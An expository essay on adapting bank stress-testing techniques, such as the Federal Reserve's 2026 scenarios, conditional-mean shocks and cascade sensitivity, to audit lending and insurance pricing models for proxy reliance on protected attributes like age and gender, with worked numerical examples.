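# Can bank stress-testing methods audit machine learning models for proxy reliance on protected attributes?

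## What bank stress tests and proxy audits each set out to find

A bank stress test calculates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. Supervisors use it to find out whether the bank would still have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, afterwards. A proxy audit checks whether the output of a statistical or machine learning model that scores or prices people depends on a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the model was not given as an input. This can happen because other inputs may carry the same information. Both exercises deal with correlated variables, which tend to rise and fall together. Bank supervisors have worked with them in this way since the financial crisis of 2007–09, while proxy auditors still lack settled methods, which raises the question of whether auditors could borrow from supervisors.

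### The supervisory stress test

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs the test under the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the crisis. It covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets, the largest of them every year and some of the smaller ones every other year.

A stress test starts with a scenario, a set of values for several economic variables, which supervisors call risk factors. In the Federal Reserve's scenario for 2026, US unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, while house prices fall 30 percent, commercial property prices 39 percent and share prices 58 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed runs the scenario through its own models, together with data that each bank supplies about its finances and risks. The models project each bank's losses, revenues, expenses and capital ratios (Federal Reserve, 2026).

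The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects $708 billion in losses over nine quarters for the 32 banks tested, including $625 billion on loans. Credit card loans lose 17.1 percent and domestic first mortgages 1.5 percent, so a bank's losses depend on what it holds as well as on the economy. Synchrony, a card lender, loses 20.7 percent of its loan balances, while the broker Charles Schwab loses 0.7 percent. Together the banks would earn $719 billion before provisions, the sums they set aside for bad loans. Provisions total $635 billion, about $10 billion more than the loan losses, because the banks also have to bring their reserves up to an appropriate level. After provisions and the losses on everything other than those loans, the 32 banks have a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion, although 17 of them end up with a loss.

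Those projections are used to calculate capital ratios, chiefly the common equity tier 1 ratio, which divides a bank's best-quality capital by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. In the 2026 scenario, the combined ratio of the 32 banks starts at 12.8 percent, falls to a low of 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter and recovers to 12.7 percent by the end. Every bank stays above the regulatory minimum of 4.5 percent.

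A bank's stress test result normally helps determine how much capital it must hold. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), each bank must hold a 4.5 percent minimum, a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5 percent that depends partly on the test, and a surcharge if it is one of the few banks that matter to the global financial system. For Citigroup that makes 4.5 + 3.6 + 3.5 = 11.6 percent. The 2026 results changed no bank's requirement, because the Fed's board voted in February 2026 to leave existing buffers alone until 2027. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the board voted 6–1 in September to average results over two years and to invite public comment on scenarios and models annually.

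### Protected attributes, proxies and unaware models

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that law or policy bars people from using in a decision. The lists differ from place to place and can be long. The French Penal Code's has 26 entries, according to *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff of the French banking and insurance supervisor that does not state the supervisor's official position.

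A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of permitted inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example from lending. A bank trains a model on twenty years of loans, and the model learns that people from one postcode often defaulted. If the bank then rejects applicants from that postcode, it harms people of a certain racial origin, even though the model had no data on skin colour. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, suggests the length of a person's credit history as a proxy for age, since it is useful to an underwriter but also reveals a good deal about how old the applicant is. A combination of inputs can reveal a protected attribute even when no single input does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history,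 which can reveal a person's gender though no one page does.

An unaware model is one that its developers trained without the protected attribute among its inputs. Leaving the attribute out was long the standard way for lenders and insurers to comply with the rules. Chhun and colleagues consider this approach largely obsolete because AI models use so many overlapping inputs that they can in practice reconstruct the missing one. They are right that more data makes the problem worse, but it can occur without AI or even much data, as a two-row table below will show.

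Lawyers and statisticians classify discrimination differently. In American law, disparate treatment means using the protected attribute to make a decision, and Sharma also includes using a proxy for it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) explains that disparate impact means a protected group gets significantly different outcomes, however they arise.

Demographic disparity is any statistical dependence of a model's outputs on the protected attribute, whatever its cause. Proxy reliance, which many papers call proxy discrimination, is the part of a model's output that arises because permitted inputs stand in for the protected attribute. If a lender bases its decisions on income in a country where older people earn more, the decisions will show a disparity by age. The disparity alone does not show whether those decisions involve proxy reliance.

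### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed a small hypothetical health insurance portfolio in which the insurer may price by smoking but not by gender. In this example, women claim more often than men among both smokers and non-smokers, and most smokers are women.

| | Claim rate, women | Claim rate, men | Share who are women | Claim rate, gender ignored | Claim rate at the whole portfolio's gender mix |
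|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 85% | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 30% | 0.176 | 0.184 |

An insurer that ignores gender counts 36 claims over 157 units of smokers' exposure (time on cover, roughly) and arrives at 0.229. Nobody has looked at a single policyholder's gender. Yet the same figure is also a weighted average of the rates for women and men, with the shares of women and men among smokers as the weights:

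0.2406 × 0.8471 + 0.1667 × 0.1529 = 0.229

Smokers therefore pay partly for smoking and partly because most of them are women. To remove the second part, Lindholm and colleagues keep the claim rates for women and men but change the weights used to average them. Women make up 85 percent of smokers but 45 percent of the whole portfolio, and using the portfolio's share lowers the smokers' rate to 0.200. The rate for non-smokers, who are mostly men, rises from 0.176 to 0.184. Women cover 47.8 percent of the portfolio's costs under the price that ignores gender and 45.7 percent under the new weights. The new rates bring in enough for 110.77 claims, but the portfolio produced 112.

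The general rule has the same shape. Write x for a person's permitted inputs and d for the value of the protected attribute. Let μ(x,d) be the average outcome among people who share both, and P(d|x) the proportion of people with inputs x whose attribute is d. Then the average outcome among everybody with inputs x is

μ(x) = Σ μ(x,d) · P(d|x)

where the sum runs over all values of d. (For an attribute such as age, which varies continuously, an integral takes the place of the sum.) The left-hand side is what a well-fitted unaware model predicts, and it contains no d. The right-hand side shows that the prediction nevertheless has a guess about d built into it. This is arithmetic, and it holds whatever the developer intended and whether or not the developer has any data on the attribute. An auditor is in a less comfortable position, because pulling the two factors on the right apart does take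 data on the attribute, or at least an estimate of it.

Two things have to be true at once before this produces proxy reliance, and Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, state them for the insurance case:

1. The permitted inputs and the protected attribute are statistically dependent, so that P(d|x) changes with x.
2. The attribute still predicts the outcome once the inputs are fixed, so that μ(x,d) changes with d.

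The effect disappears if either condition is missing. If women made up 45 percent of both smokers and non-smokers, the last two columns of the table would be identical. If women and men with the same smoking habits claimed at the same rate, the weights would make no difference, because any weighted average of two equal numbers is that same number.

Not everyone thinks an auditor should look at both conditions. The framework *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) borrows a distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use, and Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, builds a test for capacity alone. The test divides a feature's values into regions, calculates what share of the people in each region belong to the protected group, and flags the feature if any region reaches a set threshold. It deliberately leaves out repayment data. Sharma objects that if the definition of a proxy involved the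 outcome, the same feature could be a proxy in one prediction task and harmless in another. That is true, and a capacity test may be sensible for a lender that has hundreds of inputs to screen before anybody builds a model. But proxy reliance is a property of a model, and it does change with the task. An input can reveal a great deal about age and still cause no proxy reliance, as long as age makes no difference to repayment among people whose inputs are the same.

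### Where the two exercises look alike

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, demonstrate one kind of proxy audit. The auditor collects a company's prices and fits two regressions, equations that relate price to a set of accepted rating factors. The first leaves out the protected attribute and the second includes it. If the weight on a rating factor shifts between the two, that factor was partly acting as a proxy for the attribute. Huang and Hooker applied the method to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula for the uncertainty of the shift flagged none of them. That formula overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. With a corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant at all 34 insurers and large enough to matter at 16. Huang and Hooker present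 the result as an illustration rather than a verdict on any one insurer, because the data covered zip codes rather than people and the protected attribute was estimated. Even so, the difference between the two formulas' results suggests that the field is still unsettled.

Bank supervisors and model auditors seem to have much the same problem. Each has a model with correlated inputs and asks how its output responds when those inputs change together. A supervisor who raised unemployment but held house prices constant would be testing banks against an unusual recession. Similarly, an auditor who changes only an applicant's income may miss how the model uses income, savings and postcode in combination.

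A bank supervisor, though, wants to know how much a bank could lose, while an auditor wants to know why a model's scores differ between groups. If a bank loses a fifth of its loan book when unemployment and house prices move together, its buffer has to cover the loss, and for that purpose it hardly matters which of the two caused it. The cause matters to the auditor because the same difference in scores between old and young applicants may come from proxy reliance or from something the lender is allowed to take into account. The question is whether a procedure that measures how far an output moves can also show an auditor why it moved. Researchers, mostly in insurance mathematics, have applied single parts of the stress test to models that score or price people. No published audit applies the whole test, so the question has to be answered one part at a time.

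An invented lender makes the question exact. Let Z be an applicant's age, which is the protected attribute, and let X1 be income and X2 savings, which the lender may use. All three are standardised, so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. They are jointly normal, the bell curve extended to several variables, with these correlations:

| | Age (Z) | Income (X1) | Savings (X2) |
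|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Z) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Income (X1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Savings (X2) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The 0.6 means that applicants who are one standard deviation older than average have incomes averaging 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The lender's model is unaware, meaning that it does not take age as an input. It uses income (X1) and savings (X2) to compute the score f = 2·X1 + X2. An applicant with average savings and an income one standard deviation above average scores 2.

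Now suppose the lender could have been working in either of two populations with the same ages, incomes and savings, which differ only in how repayment, Y, is determined. The noise in each is random variation independent of the other variables.

- Population A: Y = 2·X1 + X2 + noise
- Population B: Y = 1.4·X1 + X2 + Z + noise

A lender that predicts repayment from income and savings alone, with enough data, arrives at the same score f in both.

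## How bank supervisors build scenarios from correlated shocks

An auditor testing how the invented lender's score responds to income has to decide how to change savings too. Bank supervisors make the same kind of decision every year for many more variables. They rely mostly on written rules, a small economic model and the record of past crises, and less than one might expect on correlations estimated from data.

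### Choosing the variables and the severity

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* gives quarterly values for 28 variables from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2029. Sixteen describe the United States: six measures of activity and prices (such as GDP and unemployment), four indexes of asset prices and market volatility, and six interest rates. The other twelve are growth, inflation and the dollar exchange rate for each of the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and developing Asia. The document includes a baseline scenario, close to what professional forecasters expect, and a severely adverse scenario, which is the one that matters for capital.

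The severely adverse scenario starts with a story in which investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, and the prices of shares and corporate bonds collapse. Households then spend less, firms cut jobs and investment, and property prices fall for two years. The Fed uses this story to decide whether each variable rises or falls, and what it calls guides to decide by how much.

Some guides work like formulas. In present conditions, unemployment must rise to at least 10 percent, which is 5.5 points above its starting level of 4.5 percent. House prices fall further when they are high relative to disposable income per head. That ratio had come down, so house prices fall 30 percent, compared with 33 percent in the 2025 scenario. Share prices fall further after they have risen a lot, and a 16 percent rise during 2025 helped increase the fall from 50 percent to 58 percent.

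Other guides give only a range. Commercial property prices may fall by 30 to 45 percent under the guide, and the Fed chose 39. The gap between mortgage rates and ten-year government bond yields may widen by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, and the Fed chose 1.3. The Fed describes its choices as near or in the upper third of the ranges, and these two are roughly two-thirds of the way from the mildest value to the harshest. The guides also cover timing. For example, two-thirds of the fall in share prices comes in the first quarter.

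The Fed makes the scenario harsher when the economy is strong and asset prices have risen, so that the test does not tighten capital requirements in the middle of a downturn. Six bank trade associations asked the Fed to recalibrate the proposed 2026 scenario and to consider risks that banks "may plausibly face", according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The final version kept the proposal's general severity.

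Readers can judge the complaint using the historical data that the Federal Reserve publishes with the scenario. The table compares each variable's worst move around the 2007–09 crisis with its move in the 2026 scenario.

| | Around the 2007–09 crisis | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.5 points in 12 quarters | up 5.5 points in 7 quarters |
| House prices | down 31% in 20 quarters | down 30% in 8 quarters |
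| Commercial property prices | down 39% in 9 quarters | down 39% in 8 quarters |
| Share prices | down 47% in 6 quarters | down 58% in 3 quarters |
| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds, peak | 6.0 points | 5.7 points |
| VIX index of share price volatility, peak | 81 | 72 |

Apart from the fall in shares, the scenario's shocks are not much deeper than those American banks have already faced, but they unfold faster. House prices took five years to reach the bottom last time, and by then shares had recovered most of their losses. In the scenario, shares and house prices reach their low points only five quarters apart. The associations therefore have a better case against the compressed timing than against the size of the shocks.

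### Keeping the paths coherent

If the Fed chose the paths of its 28 variables separately, they could easily contradict one another. It therefore uses the guides to set some paths and feeds them into a small model of the US economy, which calculates others. The model uses three well-known relationships, and the calculation starts with unemployment.

1. Okun's law links unemployment to output. Given the path for unemployment, GDP falls 4.6 percent by the second quarter of 2027.
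2. The Phillips curve links unemployment to inflation. With so many people out of work, inflation drops from 2.8 percent to 1 percent by the end of 2026.
3. The Taylor rule describes how a central bank sets interest rates in response to inflation and spare capacity. It takes the three-month Treasury rate from 3.7 percent to 0.1 percent.

Five-year and ten-year government bond yields follow the guides down to their low point, and the Fed uses the model to project them from there. It sets the foreign variables more simply, by copying how far each departed from forecasts or from earlier levels during the 2007–09 crisis. The dollar therefore gains about 15 percent against the euro and the pound but falls 1 percent against the yen, much as it did in 2008.

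This kind of coherence depends on the model. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment also peaked at 10 percent, but GDP fell 7.8 percent. The Fed attributes the difference to the new model and to different starting conditions. Two defensible scenarios with the same unemployment peak can therefore differ by more than three percentage points in how far GDP falls. An auditor who has to estimate what an applicant's savings would be at a different income should expect disagreements of similar size.

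The results published in June 2026 show how hard it is to guess from the scenario alone what it will do to banks. Shares, commercial property and corporate bonds all did worse than in the 2025 scenario. Even so, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 points, the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The Federal Reserve gives several reasons. Loan balances had grown by about 10 percent, which together with the harsher variables meant larger loan losses. Banks had also become more profitable, and interest rates fell less than in the previous scenario. The smaller fall in rates had two opposite effects: banks gained less on the bonds they held, but they earned more interest. (The comparison is a little loose, because the 2026 test covered 32 banks and the 2025 test 22.)

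### The global market shock

A recession that unfolds over nine quarters is a poor test of a trading desk, which can lose large sums in a week. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed therefore adds a global market shock, a long list of sudden changes in share prices, exchange rates, bond yields, commodity prices, credit spreads and option prices. The 2026 test applies this shock to the positions that banks held on 17 October 2025. It counts the whole loss in the first quarter, which lowers the capital ratio for the rest of the test.

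The size of each change depends on how quickly a bank could exit or hedge the position under stress. The Fed allows one month for shares, currencies and government bonds, and three months for hard-to-sell assets such as some securitised loans. It can base the changes on one past episode, on several, or on an event that has never happened. Eight of the 32 banks face both the market shock and the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most after the shock.

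The market shock has its own scenario, which in 2026 contradicts the main one. In the market shock, markets come to expect a recession with persistently high inflation, somewhat as in the oil crisis of the 1970s, and government bond yields rise at every maturity. In the main scenario they fall, with the ten-year yield down 1.8 points within a year. A bank therefore has to survive rising yields on its trading desk and falling yields in its loan book in the same quarter. No single economy would produce both, but this is tolerable for setting capital because the Fed wants to test each business under adverse conditions and does not need one consistent scenario for all of them.

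Using a single market shock creates a more awkward problem, because a desk's result depends on the direction of that year's shock. Yields fell in the 2025 shock and rose in the 2026 one. A desk that profits when yields rise would have had a bad test in 2025 and a comfortable one in 2026 without changing anything.

The Fed's board changed this on 30 September 2026, when it approved the final stress test rules. Banks with large trading books will now face two market shocks every year, and each bank's result will use whichever shock causes it the larger loss, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı* (2026). The losses are not added together, so a bank that would lose $4 billion in one shock and $7 billion in the other gets a result based on $7 billion. The Fed may also judge two neighbouring banks on different shocks.

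The same rules update the framework for designing the main scenario and finalize the models for 2027. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed this framework, and the Fed followed that proposal in designing the 2026 scenario. The journalist 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the final rules are largely the same as the proposals, so the guides and the small model described above should remain the core of the method.

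The European Banking Authority runs a stress test across the European Union every two years, using an adverse scenario written by the European Systemic Risk Board. Banks calculate their own losses by a common method and supervisors then challenge the results, whereas the Fed relies on its own models. The Bank of England also tests the largest British banks every two years. In its 2025 scenario, a global supply shock drove up inflation, and the Bank's interest rate rose to 8 percent even though unemployment reached 8.5 percent and house prices fell 28 percent. The Fed's main scenario also combines high unemployment with falling house prices, but its interest rate is near zero. Both combinations are possible, and a bank that can withstand one may not withstand the other.

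### The statistics of a correlated shock

*Stress Testing in a Value at Risk Framework* (Kupiec, 1998) describes a purely statistical way to fill in a scenario. The designer picks values for a few variables and sets every other variable to its average value given those choices. Of the stress-testing methods, this one looks easiest to adapt to a proxy audit.

Divide the variables into those the designer fixes, X1, and the rest, X2, and measure each as a distance from its own average, which statisticians call centring. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, the table that records how strongly each pair of variables varies together. Σ11 is the part of it that concerns only the fixed variables, and Σ21 is the part that links the rest to the fixed ones. If s is the chosen set of values, then

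E[X2 | X1 = s] = Σ21 Σ11⁻¹ s

The formula is exact when the variables are jointly normal. For other distributions, it gives the best linear prediction.

Take three risk factors in standard deviations, with invented correlations:

| | Unemployment | House prices | Commercial property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| House prices | −0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Commercial property | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

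Suppose the designer raises unemployment by 3 and fixes nothing else. With one fixed variable, the formula is a multiplication, so house prices move to −0.6 × 3 = −1.8 and commercial property to −0.5 × 3 = −1.5.

Now suppose the designer also wants house prices at −3. It is tempting to add the two effects on commercial property, −0.5 × 3 and 0.7 × (−3), and get −3.6. But this counts the same bad news twice, because higher unemployment already implies much of the fall in house prices. The inverse matrix Σ11⁻¹ removes the overlap. Here it turns the shocks (3, −3) into (1.875, −1.875), and commercial property comes out at

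−0.5 × 1.875 + 0.7 × (−1.875) = −2.25

The conditional mean is an average, and actual values can fall well above or below it. In this example, fixing the other two variables removes only half of the variance of commercial property, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.7. A value of −3 would be unlikely but plausible. Designers who want to account for such outcomes need to search for the worst plausible case, because the conditional mean doesn't identify it.

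An alternative to correlated shocks is to change one variable and hold the others fixed. If unemployment rises by 3 percentage points but house and commercial property prices don't change, a bank that lends against office buildings appears to lose nothing on those loans. This test is useful for measuring how sensitive a bank is to one variable, but it doesn't show what the bank would lose in a recession.

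A third approach is to replay a past crisis, giving every variable the change it underwent in, say, 2008. This avoids having to estimate the correlations between variables, and the combination of changes is clearly possible because it has already happened. But there have been few crises, and each had its own peculiarities. Assets created since a crisis have no recorded price from it, and banks may have sold the assets that caused their losses.

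The conditional mean also ignores the direction of causation. If the designer fixes share prices, the formula will change unemployment whether falling shares cause job losses or job losses cause shares to fall. This is acceptable for a bank supervisor, who needs only a realistic combination of values, but not for an auditor, who needs to identify the cause.

### When the correlations change

All of this assumes that the designer knows Σ. A matrix estimated from quiet years can be badly wrong in a crisis, which is when the designer needs it. The next table shows the size of the problem, using the quarterly history in the Federal Reserve scenario document. For each of three twelve-quarter periods, it gives the correlation of quarterly changes in share prices with changes in the BBB spread (the extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds over ten-year government bonds) and in the ten-year government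 yield. It also gives the change in the spread and in the yield that the conditional-mean formula predicts for a 10 percent fall in share prices.

| | Shares and BBB spread | Predicted change in spread | Shares and ten-year yield | Predicted change in yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–06 | −0.06 | +0.03 points | −0.34 | +0.28 points |
| 2007–09 | −0.90 | +0.93 points | +0.75 | −0.21 points |
| 2022–24 | −0.66 | +0.20 points | −0.64 | +0.33 points |

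These figures are rough because they come from twelve quarters of rounded data. The true correlation behind the −0.06, for example, could easily have been −0.3. Even so, the differences are too big to ignore. A designer who had estimated the matrix at the end of 2006 and applied the 58 percent fall in shares from the 2026 scenario would have predicted that the BBB spread would widen by about 0.2 points, or by about 0.8 with a correlation of −0.3. With the 2007–09 matrix, the predicted widening is 5.4 points, compared with 4.7 in the Fed's scenario.

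In quiet times, the spread moves mostly for reasons that have little to do with the stock market. In a panic, markets move mainly because investors want to get rid of anything that might default, and many have to sell whatever they can to repay their own debts. Assets that seemed unrelated then fall together, so holding a mixture of them protects a bank less than it expected.

Correlations strengthen mechanically in volatile periods, even when the underlying relationship hasn't changed, as Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon pointed out in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002). Suppose the spread always responds to shares in the same way, plus some noise of its own. When shares swing more widely, they account for more of the spread's movement relative to the noise, so the correlation strengthens. Shares were about three times as volatile in 2007–09 as in 2004–06. If the response and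 the noise had stayed as they were in the earlier period, the extra volatility would have moved the correlation only from −0.06 to about −0.18. Even an initial correlation of −0.3 would have reached only about −0.7, and the actual figure was −0.90. The response itself had probably changed, as the predicted changes in the table also suggest.

Bond yields pose a different problem because their correlation with shares changed sign. In 2008, shares fell because demand was collapsing, and government bonds gained value as the Fed cut interest rates. In 2022, the Fed raised rates in response to inflation, and shares and government bonds fell together. From the end of 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, shares lost 26 percent while the ten-year yield doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. A single matrix estimated over both episodes would average the two and might show yields hardly responding to shares,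 even though they responded in both episodes.

The simplest remedy is to estimate Σ from turbulent periods only. A designer can sort past data into quiet and turbulent periods, calculate a matrix for each, and use the turbulent one to fill in the scenario. This method relies on a small sample and assumes that the next crisis will resemble the ones in it.

A designer can also change the correlations by hand to explore what would happen if markets moved together more closely than they ever have. This takes care because correlations constrain one another. In the invented table, the designer might strengthen the correlation between unemployment and house prices to −0.95 and the one between house prices and commercial property to 0.95, but leave the one between unemployment and commercial property at −0.5. No set of data could have those correlations. If commercial property follows house prices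 almost exactly, and house prices move almost exactly opposite to unemployment, then commercial property must also move opposite to unemployment, with a correlation of about −0.8 or stronger. Software given these impossible correlations may calculate a negative variance for some combination of assets, which is meaningless.

Blending avoids the trap. Take the matrix from quiet times and the one from a crisis, and mix them:

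Σ(λ) = (1 − λ) Σ_quiet + λ Σ_crisis, with λ between 0 and 1

A mixture of two valid matrices is always valid, so the designer can increase λ gradually and see how the scenario and the bank's losses change.

Blending does not help much when a correlation changes sign, as it did for shares and yields, because an even blend of the positive and negative correlations gives the same misleading average. Running a separate scenario for each sign is safer. The Fed's two annual market shocks could do this if yields rise in one and fall in the other.

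## Applying correlated shocks to a model's inputs

An auditor can use almost the same conditional-mean calculation that fills in bank scenarios. The auditor shocks the protected attribute instead of unemployment, shifts the model's permitted inputs by the amount their dependence on that attribute implies, and records how much the model's output changes.

The invented lender shows how this works. If the auditor raises age by one standard deviation, income rises by 0.6 on average and savings by 0.3, because those are their correlations with age. The score f = 2·X1 + X2 therefore changes by

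2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.5

Other shocks give other answers:

| Shock | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age up by 1, inputs follow | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Age up by 1, nothing else moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income up by 1, nothing else moves | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Income up by 1, savings follow | +1 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Any unaware model would produce the zero in the second row, however much it relied on proxies, because age is not an input. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, call the difference between the first two rows a "bouncing effect", because the attribute reaches the output only through another input. They measure influence as a share of the output's variance, once including correlations and once excluding them. When a variable acts only through another, the first measure is positive and the second is zero.

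The score moves by 1.5 in both populations, A and B, so the size of the movement doesn't show whether any of it is proxy reliance.

### Cascade sensitivity

Adding 0.6 to everyone's income works when all the variables are jointly normal. Real incomes are skewed, and the gap between young and old may be wider among high earners than among low earners. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2021), in *Cascade Sensitivity Measures*, deal with this for insurance risk models. They start from a formula called the inverse Rosenblatt transform, which rebuilds a set of dependent variables from one of them plus independent random numbers. Applied to the lender, it amounts to four steps:

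1. Find where an applicant's income ranks among people of the same age.
2. Find where the applicant's savings rank among people of the same age and income.
3. Change the applicant's age.
4. Give the applicant the income that has the same rank among people of the new age, and then the savings that have the same rank among people of the new age and new income.

With the lender's correlations, the formula is

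X1 = 0.6·Z + 0.8·T1

X2 = 0.3·Z + 0.4·T1 + 0.87·T2

where T1 and T2 are independent standard normal variables that stand for the two ranks. Take an applicant one standard deviation younger than average, with an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.1. Then T1 = 1 and T2 = 0, which means that the applicant earns more than 84 percent of people of that age and has typical savings for someone of that age and income. The score is 0.5. If the auditor raises the applicant's age to the average and keeps T1 and T2 fixed, income becomes 0.8, savings become 0.4 and the score becomes 2.0. The applicant still earns more than 84 percent of people of the same age.

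The auditor could instead rank savings first and income second. Individual applicants may then get different values, but Pesenti and colleagues proved that the sensitivity is the same.

Cascade sensitivity is the rate at which a summary of the output changes as this shock grows from zero. The summary can be the mean or, as is common in insurance, the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst outcomes. The sensitivity is the sum of a direct effect and one indirect effect for each other input. For the lender's average score, the direct effect of age is 0, the effect through income is 1.2 and the effect through savings is 0.3. An auditor would want this breakdown because it identifies the inputs that carry the effect.

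One of the paper's insurance examples shows how large the indirect part can be. An insurer has two lines of business with identical loss distributions, and inflation multiplies the losses on both. The lines differ only in their correlation with inflation, which is 0.8 for the first and zero for the second. A stress on the worst tenth of outcomes gives the first line a cascade sensitivity of 51.15 and the second 13.96. Of the 51.15, 26.02 is direct and 19.43 comes through inflation. A test that moved one input at a time would still rank the first line higher, at 26.02 against 11.10, but it would miss about half of the first line's effect.

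The method does not require access to the model's code. Pesenti and colleagues applied it to a commercial model of a London insurance portfolio with 72 inputs, using only 500,000 simulated sets of inputs and outputs that the model's owner supplied. Outside auditors often have similarly limited access. With only a sample, however, the method gives the total sensitivity but not the breakdown, which requires knowing or estimating how the output responds to each input.

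Like the conditional mean, cascade sensitivity does not account for which variable causes which, as Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2023) acknowledge in *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models*. This does little harm for age and income, since income does not affect age. It matters more for disability, because poor health can cause poverty and poverty can also damage health. The estimated effect of a shock to disability would then include some effects of low income, wrongly attributed to disability.

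### Marginal fairness

Huang and Pesenti (2025), in *Marginal Fairness*, apply cascade sensitivity to protected attributes. They consider an insurer that may use gender to estimate costs but may not let it influence prices, as under European Union rules. They call a price marginally fair if a small change in the distribution of the protected attribute does not change the price. In the cascade version, the permitted inputs change with the attribute. If the insurer knows that an input causes the attribute, it can leave that input out of the cascade, which partly answers the objection about disability.

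Their simulated study has one permitted input X, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one protected attribute D, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The correlation between them is 0.5, and the cost is Y = 1 + 2X + D + noise. Customers whose permitted input is x have an average D of 3 + x. The sensitivities of their expected cost are

direct effect only: 1 × (3 + x)

with the cascade: (1 + 2 × 0.5 × ½) × (3 + x) = 1.5 × (3 + x)

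where ½ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. For a customer with an average X these come to 3 and 4.5, so a test of the direct effect alone would miss a third of the total.

The factor 3 + x appears because Huang and Pesenti multiply the attribute by a number slightly above one, whereas the lender's auditor added a fixed amount. The effect of multiplying depends on where the attribute's scale has its zero. The lender's standardised age has a mean of zero, so multiplying it makes older applicants older and younger applicants younger, and the average score does not change. Adding one standard deviation to everybody's age changes the average score by 1.5. An auditor should therefore prefer the additive shock for any attribute without a natural zero.

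Removing the sensitivity can also push prices below an insurer's costs. In the version of the simulation without the cascade, the marginally fair price is (1 + 2x) multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the average D moves away from zero. At x = 0 the factor is 0.25, so a customer who costs 4 on average would pay 0.25. The insurer would have to scale its prices back up, and Huang and Pesenti note that methods for rebalancing a portfolio exist.

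They also tested the approach on 100,000 French third-party motor policies, with gender as the protected attribute. They fitted one cost model with gender and one without it on 70 percent of the policies, and then priced the other 30 percent in three ways:

| Price in euros | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 4.82 | 71.89 | 1,599.57 |
| Marginally fair | 4.60 | 67.89 | 1,506.90 |
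| Gender averaged out, as Lindholm and colleagues propose | 2.86 | 61.67 | 1,557.90 |

The marginally fair price was lower than the unaware price for every policyholder, by a median of 3.76 euros and a maximum of 115.23 euros. It separated policyholders who are cheaper to insure from those who are more expensive about as well as the other two prices did. Prices were most sensitive to gender among drivers aged 18 to 27, and within each age group the average sensitivity was similar for men and women.

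This study is weaker evidence for correlated shocks than it may appear. Gender depends only weakly on the other variables in the French data, so Huang and Pesenti left out the cascade and used only the direct effect. The third row of the table is also odd, because with such weak dependence, averaging out gender should hardly change anyone's price, yet the median falls by 14 percent. Much of that difference probably comes from fitting two separate cost models. The cascade version has so far been shown to work on simulated data, where the designers chose the dependence and therefore knew it.

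### Attributes that come in categories

Raising age by one standard deviation makes sense, but there is no equivalent for gender or ethnicity, so Huang and Pesenti change the share of people in each category instead. In their mortgage example, men tend to earn more than women, so raising the share of men shifts the whole income distribution upwards.

The particular rule they use has an awkward property. If p is the share of people in the category coded 1, the shock changes it to

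p(δ) = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / (1 + δ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the size of the shock. With δ = 0.2, a share of 80 percent falls to 76 percent and a share of 20 percent rises to 24 percent. A share of 50 percent stays at 50 percent whatever the shock. If half of a lender's applicants were women, the measured sensitivity to gender would be zero even for a model that used gender openly. An auditor can avoid this by simply raising the share of one group by a fixed number of percentage points.

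*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) instead smooths the categories. If a dataset codes women as 0 and men as 1, the paper replaces these codes with a continuous variable whose values cluster tightly around 0 and 1. It also extends the cost model so that a value close to 1 gives the same prediction as 1. The auditor can then multiply the smoothed variable by a number slightly above 1, as for a continuous attribute. As the clusters get narrower, the smoothed variable approaches the original one.

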